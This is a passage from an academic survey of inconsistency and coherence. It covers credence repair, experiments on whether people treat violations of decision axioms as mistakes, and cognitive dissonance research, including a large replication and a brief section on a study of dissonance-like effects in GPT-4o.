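Another objection is that different people may reach different equilibria. Someone who shares Nora's initial judgments but is less sure about the surgeon might decide that both the push and the trapdoor are acceptable. T. M. Scanlon replies that Nora needn't regard this person's conclusions as justified just because he followed the method conscientiously. She can trace where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If she finds no mistake on either side, she can conclude that both views are equally justified. Rawls acknowledged that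 even one person might reach several equilibria. The possibility of multiple equilibria is a serious problem for anyone who expects the method to identify a single moral truth, but less so for someone who wants to repair an inconsistency, since there may be several good ways to do that.

Singer has a different complaint, that the wide version is "close to vacuous" because its defenders treat every criticism of the method as one more argument to consider within it. Scanlon largely accepts this, but points out that the method does rule out treating any class of judgments as justified in advance or excluding one from the start. The method is also much less precise than AGM. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, found almost no earlier attempts to state it formally and built their own model.

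### Whether moving towards coherence always helps

Most theories of belief revision describe perfectly rational agents, and Lin thinks theorists still need to explain what this implies for ordinary people. Julia Staffel asks a similar question about credences. Most people will never make all their credences coherent, so she asks whether they benefit from getting closer to coherence.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation. The table shows her inaccuracy before and after some possible changes to these credences, measured by squared error as in the accuracy argument.

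| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation. Lowering only her credence in the claim, to 0.6, would make her coherent but less accurate if the claim is true. Lowering both credences by 0.1, to 0.7 and 0.3, would make her coherent and more accurate whether or not the claim is true. These are the coherent credences closest to her original ones. Going only halfway, to 0.75 and 0.35, would leave her incoherent but still improve her accuracy in either case. It would also reduce a bookmaker's guaranteed profit from $20 to $10 if he sold her two tickets, one that pays $100 if the claim is true and one that pays $100 if it is false.

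Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, uses results like these to argue that being less incoherent is better, even for people who will never be fully coherent. Moving straight towards the closest coherent credences is guaranteed to increase accuracy, but the change to 0.6 and 0.4 shows that not every way of becoming coherent has this guarantee.

Even the guaranteed method may not be the best one, as the earlier case of the man who knew his coin's bias showed. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses a similar case, in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 percent chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. He should raise his credence in tails to 0.8, which would give him an average score of 0.32 (lower is better), compared with 0.50 for the closest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5.

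Konek shows that the wrong repair can also lead Joshua to make worse decisions. Suppose he has to choose between two bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Risky | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Joshua will choose the risky bet, which is better on average, if he relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, and the safe bet if he relies on his credence of 0.2 in tails. After changing both credences to 0.5, he will choose the safe bet whichever one he uses. He can no longer lose money to a Dutch book, but he also no longer has a chance of choosing the better bet.

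Moving to the closest coherent credences is a sensible default for someone with no other information, but Joshua knows the coin's bias, just as the woman with the bird might have found a ring on its leg. Staffel doesn't deny this. She presents her theory as a way of evaluating credences, not as advice on how to change them, and she notes that people may have better uses for their mental energy. Konek thinks her approach needs only a small correction. He would measure the practical value of credences by how well they guide decisions instead of by how far a bookmaker could exploit them. He argues that some way of approaching coherence is still guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value if the measures of the two are similar enough.

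Learning something new can also undo a repair. Babic (2020), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that ordinary Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person more or less coherent, depending on what she happens to learn. Suppose a traveller has these credences about a storm and her ferry:

| | Ferry runs | Ferry doesn't run | Either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
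| No storm | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Her only mistake is in the first row, where 0.06 and 0.06 add up to 0.12 instead of 0.10. To update, she divides the credences in the relevant row by the last number in that row. If there is no storm, she ends up with credences of 0.5 that the ferry will run and 0.5 that it won't, which are coherent. If there is a storm, she ends up with 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so her error has grown from 0.02 to 0.2.

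## Whether people regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes

People have a motive to repair an inconsistency only if they think they have made a mistake. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people think so by offering them choices between gambles, where a broken rule is fairly easy to spot. The experimenters have to find out whether people really break rules such as transitivity, and whether those who do would rather change their choices or give up the rule.

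### Tversky's cycles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences. He offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five, in which smaller prizes came with better chances of winning. In 2007 dollars, the set ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $28 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40. The chance of winning differed by only 1 in 24 between neighbouring gambles, so a student might ignore that difference and choose the bigger prize, but prefer the better chance when comparing the two ends of the set. Each student saw every pair 20 times, and Tversky counted the gamble a student chose more often as the one the student preferred. By this measure, some students had cyclic preferences.

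Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued in 2011 that the measure can find cycles where there are none. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
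| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

If the student keeps offering her pairs of places, she will choose the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences would count as cyclic on Tversky's measure, even though her ranking on any given day has no cycle.

However, rankings that change but are always consistent can't produce every pattern of choices. Suppose a second professor chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each. Whenever he ranks C above A, he must also rank B above A or C above B. Each of those happens only 10 percent of the time, so he can't choose C over A more than 20 percent of the time. In general, if P(A, B) is how often someone chooses A over B, consistent rankings require that P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) is at most 1. If the second professor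 chooses C over A 30 percent of the time, his total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is too high, although his choices show no inconsistency by Tversky's measure. The first professor's total is exactly 1, which is within the limit.

Six of Tversky's eight students went over this limit, but only one by a statistically significant margin. Tversky had also picked the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, only two of the 54 resulting sets of choices went significantly over the limit, and both came from the same student.

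This is good evidence that stable cycles are rare, but the test can miss unstable ones. Someone who cycled in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest would choose each option in a pair half the time and pass easily. The test also assumes that a person's answers are independent, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has disputed. He uses error models and repeated questions to estimate how often people choose by mistake, and then how many have truly cyclic preferences, and has mostly found few who do. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani also considered how long people took to choose, and concluded that a minority of the cycles in their data were genuine.

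Most of these experiments also force people to pick one of two gambles, even if they have no preference between them. A few such choices can easily form a cycle, in which someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Some apparent cycles in people's preferences may therefore come from a lack of preference.

### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Whether or not people have cyclic preferences, they regularly break other axioms of decision theory. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied whether people regard these choices as mistakes. They count a choice as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding which axiom it breaks and how.

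Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules, explained with coloured circles that stood for lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect what they earned. Two of the rules were transitivity and independence. The other four axioms were:

- **Irrelevant alternatives**: if you choose A from A, B and C, you also choose A when only A and B are available.
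- **Dominance**: if one lottery gives you a better chance of winning more than any given amount, you choose that one.
- **Branch independence**: if two lotteries share an outcome, replacing it in both with another outcome doesn't change your choice.
- **Consistency**: you choose the same way whenever you face the same pair.

The students then chose among lotteries that had led people to choose inconsistently in earlier experiments. Whenever a student's choices clashed with a rule she had selected, she saw both on one screen. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. There were 468 clashes. The table gives percentages and leaves out the few clashes in which students did something else.

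| Axiom | Students who selected it | Clashes: changed lotteries | Clashes: dropped axiom | Clashes: changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Dominance | 90 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | 83 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency | 85 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| All six | about 85 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

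Students who selected an axiom broke it about as often as students who didn't. But when they resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices in favor of one or the other, they sided with the axiom 79 percent of the time. Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, had similarly reversed a preference that broke his axioms and said he had corrected an error.

To test whether students would follow any rule an experimenter gave them, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A". Only about 10 percent of students selected these opposite rules, and when students resolved a conflict between one and their own choices, they favored the rule only 36 percent of the time.

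The behavior of the students who changed nothing is harder to interpret. Some may have been tired. In a version where students had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they left 33 percent of clashes unchanged at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last. Others may have thought the axiom was a good general rule that didn't suit the particular case.

### Differences between the axioms

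The overall figure of 47 percent combines axioms with very different results. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, giving each student equal weight regardless of how many clashes they had. They found only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, for which students corrected their lottery choices to fit the axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite.

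For consistency and branch independence, this may reflect a lack of data. Students corrected 79 percent of their clashes with consistency, but so few selected its opposite that there were only seven clashes for comparison. The result for independence is more secure, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online study of that axiom with 500 people. Participants changed their lotteries to fit independence in 31 percent of clashes with it, and the figure for its opposite was the same.

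Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Participants who had broken the axiom corrected an average of 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The original finding holds for this axiom, but the effect is much smaller. The new participants also seem to have been less careful or more confused, since 51 percent selected the opposite rule, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory.

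The weak result for independence fits an older experiment. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people problems in which many people violate that axiom, much like the earlier choice between $1 million for sure and an even chance of $3 million. They then showed the participants arguments for and against their choices, and few changed their minds. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but Bayle and colleagues cite two much larger studies by Humphrey and Kruse, from 2024 and 2025, with similar results.

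People may leave conflicts between their choices and independence unresolved because they understand the axiom and reject it, or because they don't fully understand what it requires. In the original experiment, independence, branch independence and dominance all involved mixing lotteries together, and students left far more conflicts with these three axioms unresolved than with the simpler ones.

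### Breaking independence into small steps

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) split independence into six simple principles to make it easier to understand. Under one of these, a 50 percent chance of a 50 percent chance of a prize is as good as a 25 percent chance of it. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and described the same investments in several ways. Whenever a student answered differently under two descriptions, they showed the student both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They also let students rank any options they had put in a cycle.

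The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. Their answers broke the six principles in 22.4 percent of possible cases at first and in 8.4 percent by the end of the second session. Cycles fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of possible cases. When students revised an inconsistent pair of answers, they most often explained that they had made a mistake at first (46 percent) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38 percent). When they kept the inconsistency, they most often explained that the two situations were different enough to justify it (57 percent of explanations).

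Before making any choices, over half of these students had said they could imagine preferring one pile of prizes to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Yet most of them removed their cycles when they had the chance. This is roughly what Worsnip's account of incoherence predicts, since he thinks people can keep cyclic preferences only while they compare two options at a time. When students declined to rank the options in a cycle, their most common reason, at 46 percent, was that they didn't know what they preferred, which sounds more like lacking a preference than having a firm cyclic one.

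Students broke one of the six principles about as often at the end (14.2 percent of cases) as at the start (13.9 percent). Under this principle, your choice between two investments shouldn't depend on whether you turned down a safe one earlier. Gustafsson's money pumps rely on a similar idea, that only the options still open matter, which resolute choosers and Thornley reject. So some of the resistance to independence may come from a principle that philosophers also dispute. But the students who broke the principle didn't become consistently bolder or more cautious after turning down the safe investment, so some of these violations may be noise.

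### Counting the people who never wanted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider their choices only if they had selected the axiom first. Their figures on revision therefore leave out anyone who disliked an axiom, broke it and would willingly have broken it again. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, included such people in a Bonn experiment with 237 participants. They also removed the opposite rules, which may have made the real axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Participants reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it.

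The lotteries also gave people a reason to break the axioms. In this one, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 62 percent chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58 percent for Lottery 2. Dominance therefore favours Lottery 1. Yet if the number is above 80, anyone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might choose Lottery 2 on purpose.

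Support for the axioms was much lower than in Ohio. It ranged from 83 percent for dominance to 68 percent for transitivity, 54 percent for consistency and 40 percent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if she ended up doing neither. Of the cases that fitted one of these descriptions, about 70 percent were intentional. But the share depends heavily on whom they count:

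| Axiom | Intentional violations, all participants | Intentional violations, only those who first endorsed the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

Herweg and colleagues point out that excluding everyone who didn't endorse an axiom at the start makes violations look more like mistakes. But including them can cause some mistakes to be counted as intentional. A participant may agree with an axiom and still decline help following it because she expects to follow it anyway or likes making her own choices. If she then breaks it without noticing and clicks through the last stage without changing anything, her violation counts as intentional. In about 70 percent of the cases counted as intentional, participants never changed their minds about the axiom, so the label covers both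 principled objectors and people who had lost interest. The true share of intentional violations probably lies between the two columns.

### Learning or complying

People who correct their inconsistent choices may only be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Pointing out an inconsistency suggests that something is wrong with it. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording did this, since it said students had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. They recommend "and" for future experiments. They also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9 percent of these, compared with 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs. So the students weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider them, though they could still have guessed that the experimenters wanted the answers to match.

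The second session provides a better test. Students who had learned something should have made fewer inconsistent choices when they came back, and they did, even though most of them faced different amounts of money. But much of the improvement was gone. The average number of cycles had fallen from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, and it was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second. Students who had found out what they wanted should also have ended both sessions with similar choices. Their final choices in the two sessions agreed 72 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for their initial choices. So they seem to have learned only a little about their preferences.

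For independence, compliance seems to explain more of the changes people made. In the online study by Nielsen and Rehbeck, participants also took a test with questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lotteries to fit the axiom as to drop it (36 against 17 percent). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27 against 30 percent). If seeing the conflict taught people that independence is a good rule, the more reflective participants should have been the most likely to adopt it. People who changed their lotteries also made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the axiom.

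A third possibility is that people have no clear preference and use the rule to settle the matter, rather than discovering an error or giving in to pressure. In a questionnaire at the end, one participant reported that the lottery choices that had clashed with the rule were the hardest to make, and this person switched all of them to what the rule recommended. Thornley's agent uses its policy in much the same way, to choose between options it can't rank.

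Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a financial adviser could improve a client's retirement account by enforcing the axioms of expected utility. An adviser who notices that a client's preferences are circular can reasonably point this out and expect the client to want to fix it. If the client violates the independence axiom, the adviser would do better to ask why, because the client may have a reason and may well agree to the correction without being persuaded.

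## Whether inconsistency drives people to change their attitudes

The students in those experiments reconsidered their choices because an experimenter had shown them an inconsistency. The American psychologist Leon Festinger thought people don't need this prompting. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), he argued that inconsistency is unpleasant in itself, like hunger, and that people often change their attitudes to get rid of the feeling.

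### Festinger's theory

Festinger's theory is about "cognitions", by which he meant anything people know or believe, including what they know about their own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if, taking just those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. His standard example is a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for him.

"Follow" has a looser meaning here than in logic. The smoker's two beliefs, that he smokes and that smoking is unhealthy, are both true, so they aren't inconsistent in the philosopher's sense. They clash with his wish to stay healthy, or his expectation that he will act sensibly. Dissonance theory therefore covers akrasia and hypocrisy as well as contradictory beliefs, and evidence for it is only indirect evidence of how people react to a contradiction.

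The strength of dissonance depends on how much conflicts with the cognition that is hardest to change, which is often the knowledge of something the person has already done. Let D be the total importance of the cognitions that conflict with it, and C the total importance of those that support it. Then:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

Suppose a man has told someone that a dull task was fun, and his conflicting knowledge that it was dull has a weight of 4. If he said this for a trivial payment with a weight of 1, his dissonance is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If he said it for a large payment with a weight of 4, his dissonance is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. These weights are invented, and psychologists have no agreed way to measure real ones. They can use the formula to predict which of two people will feel more dissonance, but not how much either will feel.

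The man can't take back what he said, but he can decide that the task was quite interesting, which might reduce the first weight from 4 to 1. If he was paid very little, this lowers his dissonance from 0.8 to 0.5. So the theory predicts that people who are paid less to say something they don't believe will come to believe it more.

### One dollar or twenty

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested this prediction on male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour giving 48 pegs a quarter turn each. The experimenter then told him that some participants heard beforehand how enjoyable the tasks were, and asked him to fill in for the assistant who usually told them, who hadn't turned up. Some students received $1 and others $20 (over $200 in today's money). They then praised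 the tasks to a woman who was supposedly the next participant. A control group skipped this part. Finally, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked all the students what they thought of it.

| Question | Control | Paid $1 | Paid $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? (−5 to +5) | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| How much did you learn? (0 to 10) | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |
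| How scientifically important was it? (0 to 10) | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| Would you take part in something similar? (−5 to +5) | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who got $1 remembered the tasks as mildly enjoyable, while the other two groups were close to neutral. The difference between the $1 and $20 groups was statistically significant only on the question about enjoyment.

Psychologists already knew that people who improvise a speech against their own opinion tend to move towards the view they argued for. One explanation was that people persuade themselves by thinking up arguments. This doesn't easily explain why a smaller payment had a larger effect, unless the students who got $1 argued harder. But when Festinger and Carlsmith had recordings of the conversations rated, the students who got $20 were, if anything, slightly more persuasive.

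The experiment was small, though, with 20 students per group in the final analysis. Festinger and Carlsmith also dropped 11 of the original 71 students, seven of them from the $1 group. Some had seen through the story or refused the money, and two had told the woman that the tasks were boring. Students who insist on telling the truth are probably the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out could exaggerate the effect.

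If the result is right, the student who got $1 changed his opinion about the pegs without any new evidence. He resolved the clash between his words and his opinion but didn't repair it, because the only thing in favor of his new opinion is that it makes him more comfortable. Way's basing principles would rule out this change for the same reason they rule out the case of the man who stops believing he ought to visit his mother because he isn't going to.

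### Rival explanations

Other psychologists accepted the result but doubted that inconsistency caused it. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the result without assuming that people feel discomfort. Someone who sees a man praise a task for $1 will conclude that he probably liked it, but if the man was paid $20, they will conclude that he wanted the money. Bem suggested that people often work out their own attitudes in the same way. When he described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the students' ratings, their guesses showed the same pattern as the real ratings.

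The other main rivals keep the discomfort but give it a different source. They also disagree with Festinger about when people won't change their minds:

| Explanation | Why the student paid $1 changes his mind | When he shouldn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance (Festinger) | His words clash with his opinion, and $1 hardly justifies them | When he has a good excuse for what he said |
| Self-perception (Bem) | He infers from his words that he liked the tasks | When he already knows clearly what he thinks |
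| Responsibility for bad consequences (Cooper and Fazio) | He freely misled someone | When his words harm nobody |
| Threat to the self (Steele) | Lying makes him doubt that he is a decent person | When something else has restored his self-respect |
| Readiness for action (Harmon-Jones) | Conflicting thoughts make it hard to act | When he isn't about to act on either thought |

In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested Bem's theory by giving students a harmless pill before asking them to write an essay against their own opinion. They told some students that the pill would make them tense. These students could blame any discomfort on the pill, and unlike others, they didn't change their attitudes. This result is hard to explain if discomfort plays no part in attitude change.

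Cooper and Russell Fazio's theory predicts that people won't change their attitudes after telling a lie that fools nobody. In 1996 Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues had students write something they didn't believe and then throw it away, so it couldn't mislead anyone. Students who felt free to refuse still changed their attitudes, which favours Festinger's theory.

Claude Steele thought that people want to protect their view of themselves as good and sensible. In a study with Thomas Liu, he found that students who had just filled in a questionnaire on a value they cared about didn't change their attitudes after writing an essay against their own view. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes affirming a value in this way as greatly reducing or even eliminating the usual attitude change. The essay still clashed with the students' opinions, so if Steele and Liu were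 right, people can be inconsistent without being bothered by it.

Harmon-Jones has a different theory of why inconsistency is unpleasant. Someone with two thoughts that would lead to different actions may take neither, and discomfort pushes him to settle on one. The theory predicts more attitude change in people who are ready to act. In one set of experiments, people who sat upright after a difficult decision came to prefer their choice more strongly than people who lay on their backs.

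These experiments are clever, but most used small groups. Zanna and Cooper had ten students per group, two of the 1996 experiments had ten and eleven, and one of Steele and Liu's had six. With so few students, a few unusual ones can determine which theory the results support.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

By the late 1960s, researchers had mostly stopped varying the payment and instead varied people's freedom to refuse. They told some participants to write an essay against their own opinion, and asked others to write one but reminded them that they could refuse. People with no choice have an excuse for writing the essay, so they should feel less dissonance and change their attitudes less. Psychologists call this design the induced-compliance experiment.

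*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports by far the largest test of this paradigm. The test was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which students who opposed a ban on alcohol at their university wrote essays about the ban. That experiment had ten students in each of three groups and an effect size of d = 2.40, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations between groups. Typical effects in social psychology are between 0.3 and 0.45, and two meta-analyses of induced compliance had estimated 0.51 and 0.81.

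The replication involved 39 laboratories in 19 countries, which recruited 4,898 students. In most laboratories, the students first gave their opinion of raising tuition fees at their university, among other topics, at least a week in advance. In the laboratory they learned that a committee was considering an increase and wanted arguments. There were three groups:

- **Free choice**: the experimenter reminded students that writing was voluntary and asked whether they were willing. They then wrote arguments for higher fees.
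- **Assigned**: the experimenter simply told students to begin. They also wrote arguments for higher fees.
- **Neutral**: students were as free to refuse as the first group, but suggested other policies for future committees to examine.

The students had up to five minutes to write, and then gave their opinion of the increase again. A journal had accepted Vaidis and colleagues' analysis plan before anyone collected data. The researchers excluded students who guessed the purpose or wouldn't be at the university the following year, those whose sessions were disturbed, and everyone from one laboratory where over half the students dropped out. This left 3,822 students. Their main analysis included students who disobeyed the instructions, whereas Festinger and Carlsmith had excluded such participants.

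| Average rating | Free choice | Assigned | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees after writing (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the first survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

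Students who chose to write in favor of higher fees changed their minds no more than students who were told to. The difference in attitude change was 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11, so even the smaller meta-analytic estimate was far too high for this experiment. Leaving out the students who disobeyed or measuring attitudes with four questions instead of one made little difference. The results didn't vary significantly between laboratories.

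Both essay groups did move about half a point further than the neutral group. They still strongly opposed higher fees, but the difference is well beyond chance. The theory might seem to hold in a simpler form, closer to Festinger's original idea, in which inconsistency changes attitudes whether or not people chose to be inconsistent. Students in both essay groups also rated themselves as more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group did, which fits this simpler form and which Bem's theory doesn't predict.

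However, the essay groups, unlike the neutral group, had spent several minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, and some of those reasons may have convinced them. If so, the students changed their minds because of new arguments, not because of inconsistency. This was also the old explanation for the improvised speeches. Festinger and Carlsmith's best evidence against it was that the size of the excuse mattered, but in the replication the excuse made no difference.

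The students' discomfort doesn't clearly support Festinger's theory either. If it had pushed them to change their minds, controlling for it statistically should have reduced the difference between the free-choice and neutral groups. Instead the difference grew, and the students who felt worst about writing were the least favourable to higher fees afterwards. This may not count against his theory, because students who changed their minds may have got rid of their discomfort by the time they were asked about it, and students who hated the idea of higher fees may have felt worse all along. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they hadn't designed the experiment to settle the matter.

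### How free the students felt

Defenders of the theory pointed to the first row of the table, where the students who were told to write rated their freedom to decline at an average of 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9, close to the midpoint. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that this group wasn't a proper comparison, because students who felt fairly free to refuse would also feel dissonance. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a sceptical article in the *New Yorker*, they add that the original paper by Croyle and Cooper reported two experiments and found the attitude change in only one.

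Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student felt rather than by what the experimenter had told them. Among students who wrote in favour of higher fees, only those who felt free shifted their attitudes towards the position they had argued. David Lishner's reanalysis also linked feeling free to greater attitude change.

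Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They agreed that the assigned students felt freer than in most earlier experiments. But low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had reported feeling even freer, and those results were still interpreted as support for the theory. As for the reanalysis, a student who hates the idea of higher fees may both feel pushed into writing the essay and refuse to change their mind afterwards. Feeling free would then be correlated with attitude change without causing it. In the neutral group, students who felt freer became less favourable to higher fees, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

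The experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that feeling free was the cause. The instructions raised the average feeling of freedom by two points but didn't affect attitudes. If attitude change increased steadily with felt freedom, the free-choice group should have changed more. Attitudes could instead change once felt freedom passes a threshold, which most students in both groups had already passed, but students' answers varied so much within each group that fewer of the assigned students should have passed it, wherever it was.

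Critics offered other explanations, including face masks, overly long essays, and the short unrelated task students did first. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a few minutes of another activity can remove the effect, it is hard to see when dissonance would affect ordinary life, since people have nearly always just been doing something else.

They also looked at the evidence that the replication is supposed to overturn. In 104 earlier studies of this kind, the average group had 16.66 participants and the median was 13.5. No study averaged more than 70 participants per group. A study comparing two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43. None of the earlier studies was preregistered.

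Small groups could also explain why the published effects are so large. With 13 people per group, a difference has to be about 0.8 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. If journals mostly published significant results, the published literature would show large effects even if the true effect was close to zero. This doesn't prove that the true effect is close to zero, but it does make a hundred studies like these weaker evidence than they sound. The point about Croyle and Cooper's second experiment makes the older evidence look even worse.

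The replication tested only one method, and Sleegers and colleagues say it doesn't disprove the theory. Participants also had little to feel bad about, since they wrote for a committee for only five minutes. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the dispute, discusses studies of military conscription and student fraternity initiations, where people have endured much more. Another project, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, examines whether people in different cultures react differently because they think of themselves differently.

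### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried the same experiment on a language model in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to give its true view of him, ignoring the essay. Its ratings moved towards whatever it had written. The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 3.2 standard deviations when the researchers assigned one kind of essay, and 4.2 when they told the model that it was free to choose but that one kind would be more useful. Lehr and colleagues accept that a model may just continue in the tone of the text so far, but argue that this wouldn't explain the effect of choice. Cummins and colleagues reply in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that GPT-4o's ratings also shift when someone else wrote the essay, and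 that irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers a great deal. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data undermine this objection, and that they never claimed the model was sentient. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who worked on the study, thinks it may be the best proof that people show the effect, because the model must have learned it from them. But GPT-4o was presumably also trained on many textbooks that describe the effect of choice as a fact, so it could imitate the effect even if people don't show it.

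### Choosing between a toaster and a radio

In the other classic test of dissonance theory, people make a choice instead of saying something they don't believe. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, such as a toaster and a radio, and let each woman choose one of two products to keep. She then rated them all again. Her rating of the chosen product usually went up and her rating of the rejected one went down, especially if she had rated them almost equally at first. According to the theory, the good points of the rejected product clash with the decision, and the woman reduces the dissonance by playing them down.

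Hundreds of studies used this free-choice experiment before the economist Keith Chen noticed a problem with it. He started with a version that used capuchin monkeys. Monkeys that seemed to like red, blue and green sweets equally first chose between red and blue. Those that chose red then tended to pick green over blue. The experimenters concluded that these monkeys liked blue less because they had rejected it.

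But suppose the monkey had slight preferences all along. Once we know that it prefers red to blue, only three rankings are possible:

| Ranking, best to worst | Choice between blue and green |
|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | Green |
| Red, blue, green | Blue |
| Green, red, blue | Green |

If the three are equally likely, the monkey will choose green two-thirds of the time without changing its mind. Its first choice revealed something about the preferences it already had.

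Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen argued in 2010 that the same problem affects experiments with ratings. Suppose a woman's real liking is 7 for the toaster and 5 for the radio, and never changes. On any occasion, though, each rating is equally likely to come out one point too high or one point too low. She always chooses the toaster. Her second ratings will on average be 7 and 5, a gap of 2, whatever she said the first time:

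| First rating, toaster | First rating, radio | First gap | Average second gap | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average apparent change over all four rows is zero. But researchers want a difficult choice, so they look for two products with nearly the same rating. They therefore keep only the third row and find that the products have moved apart by two points.

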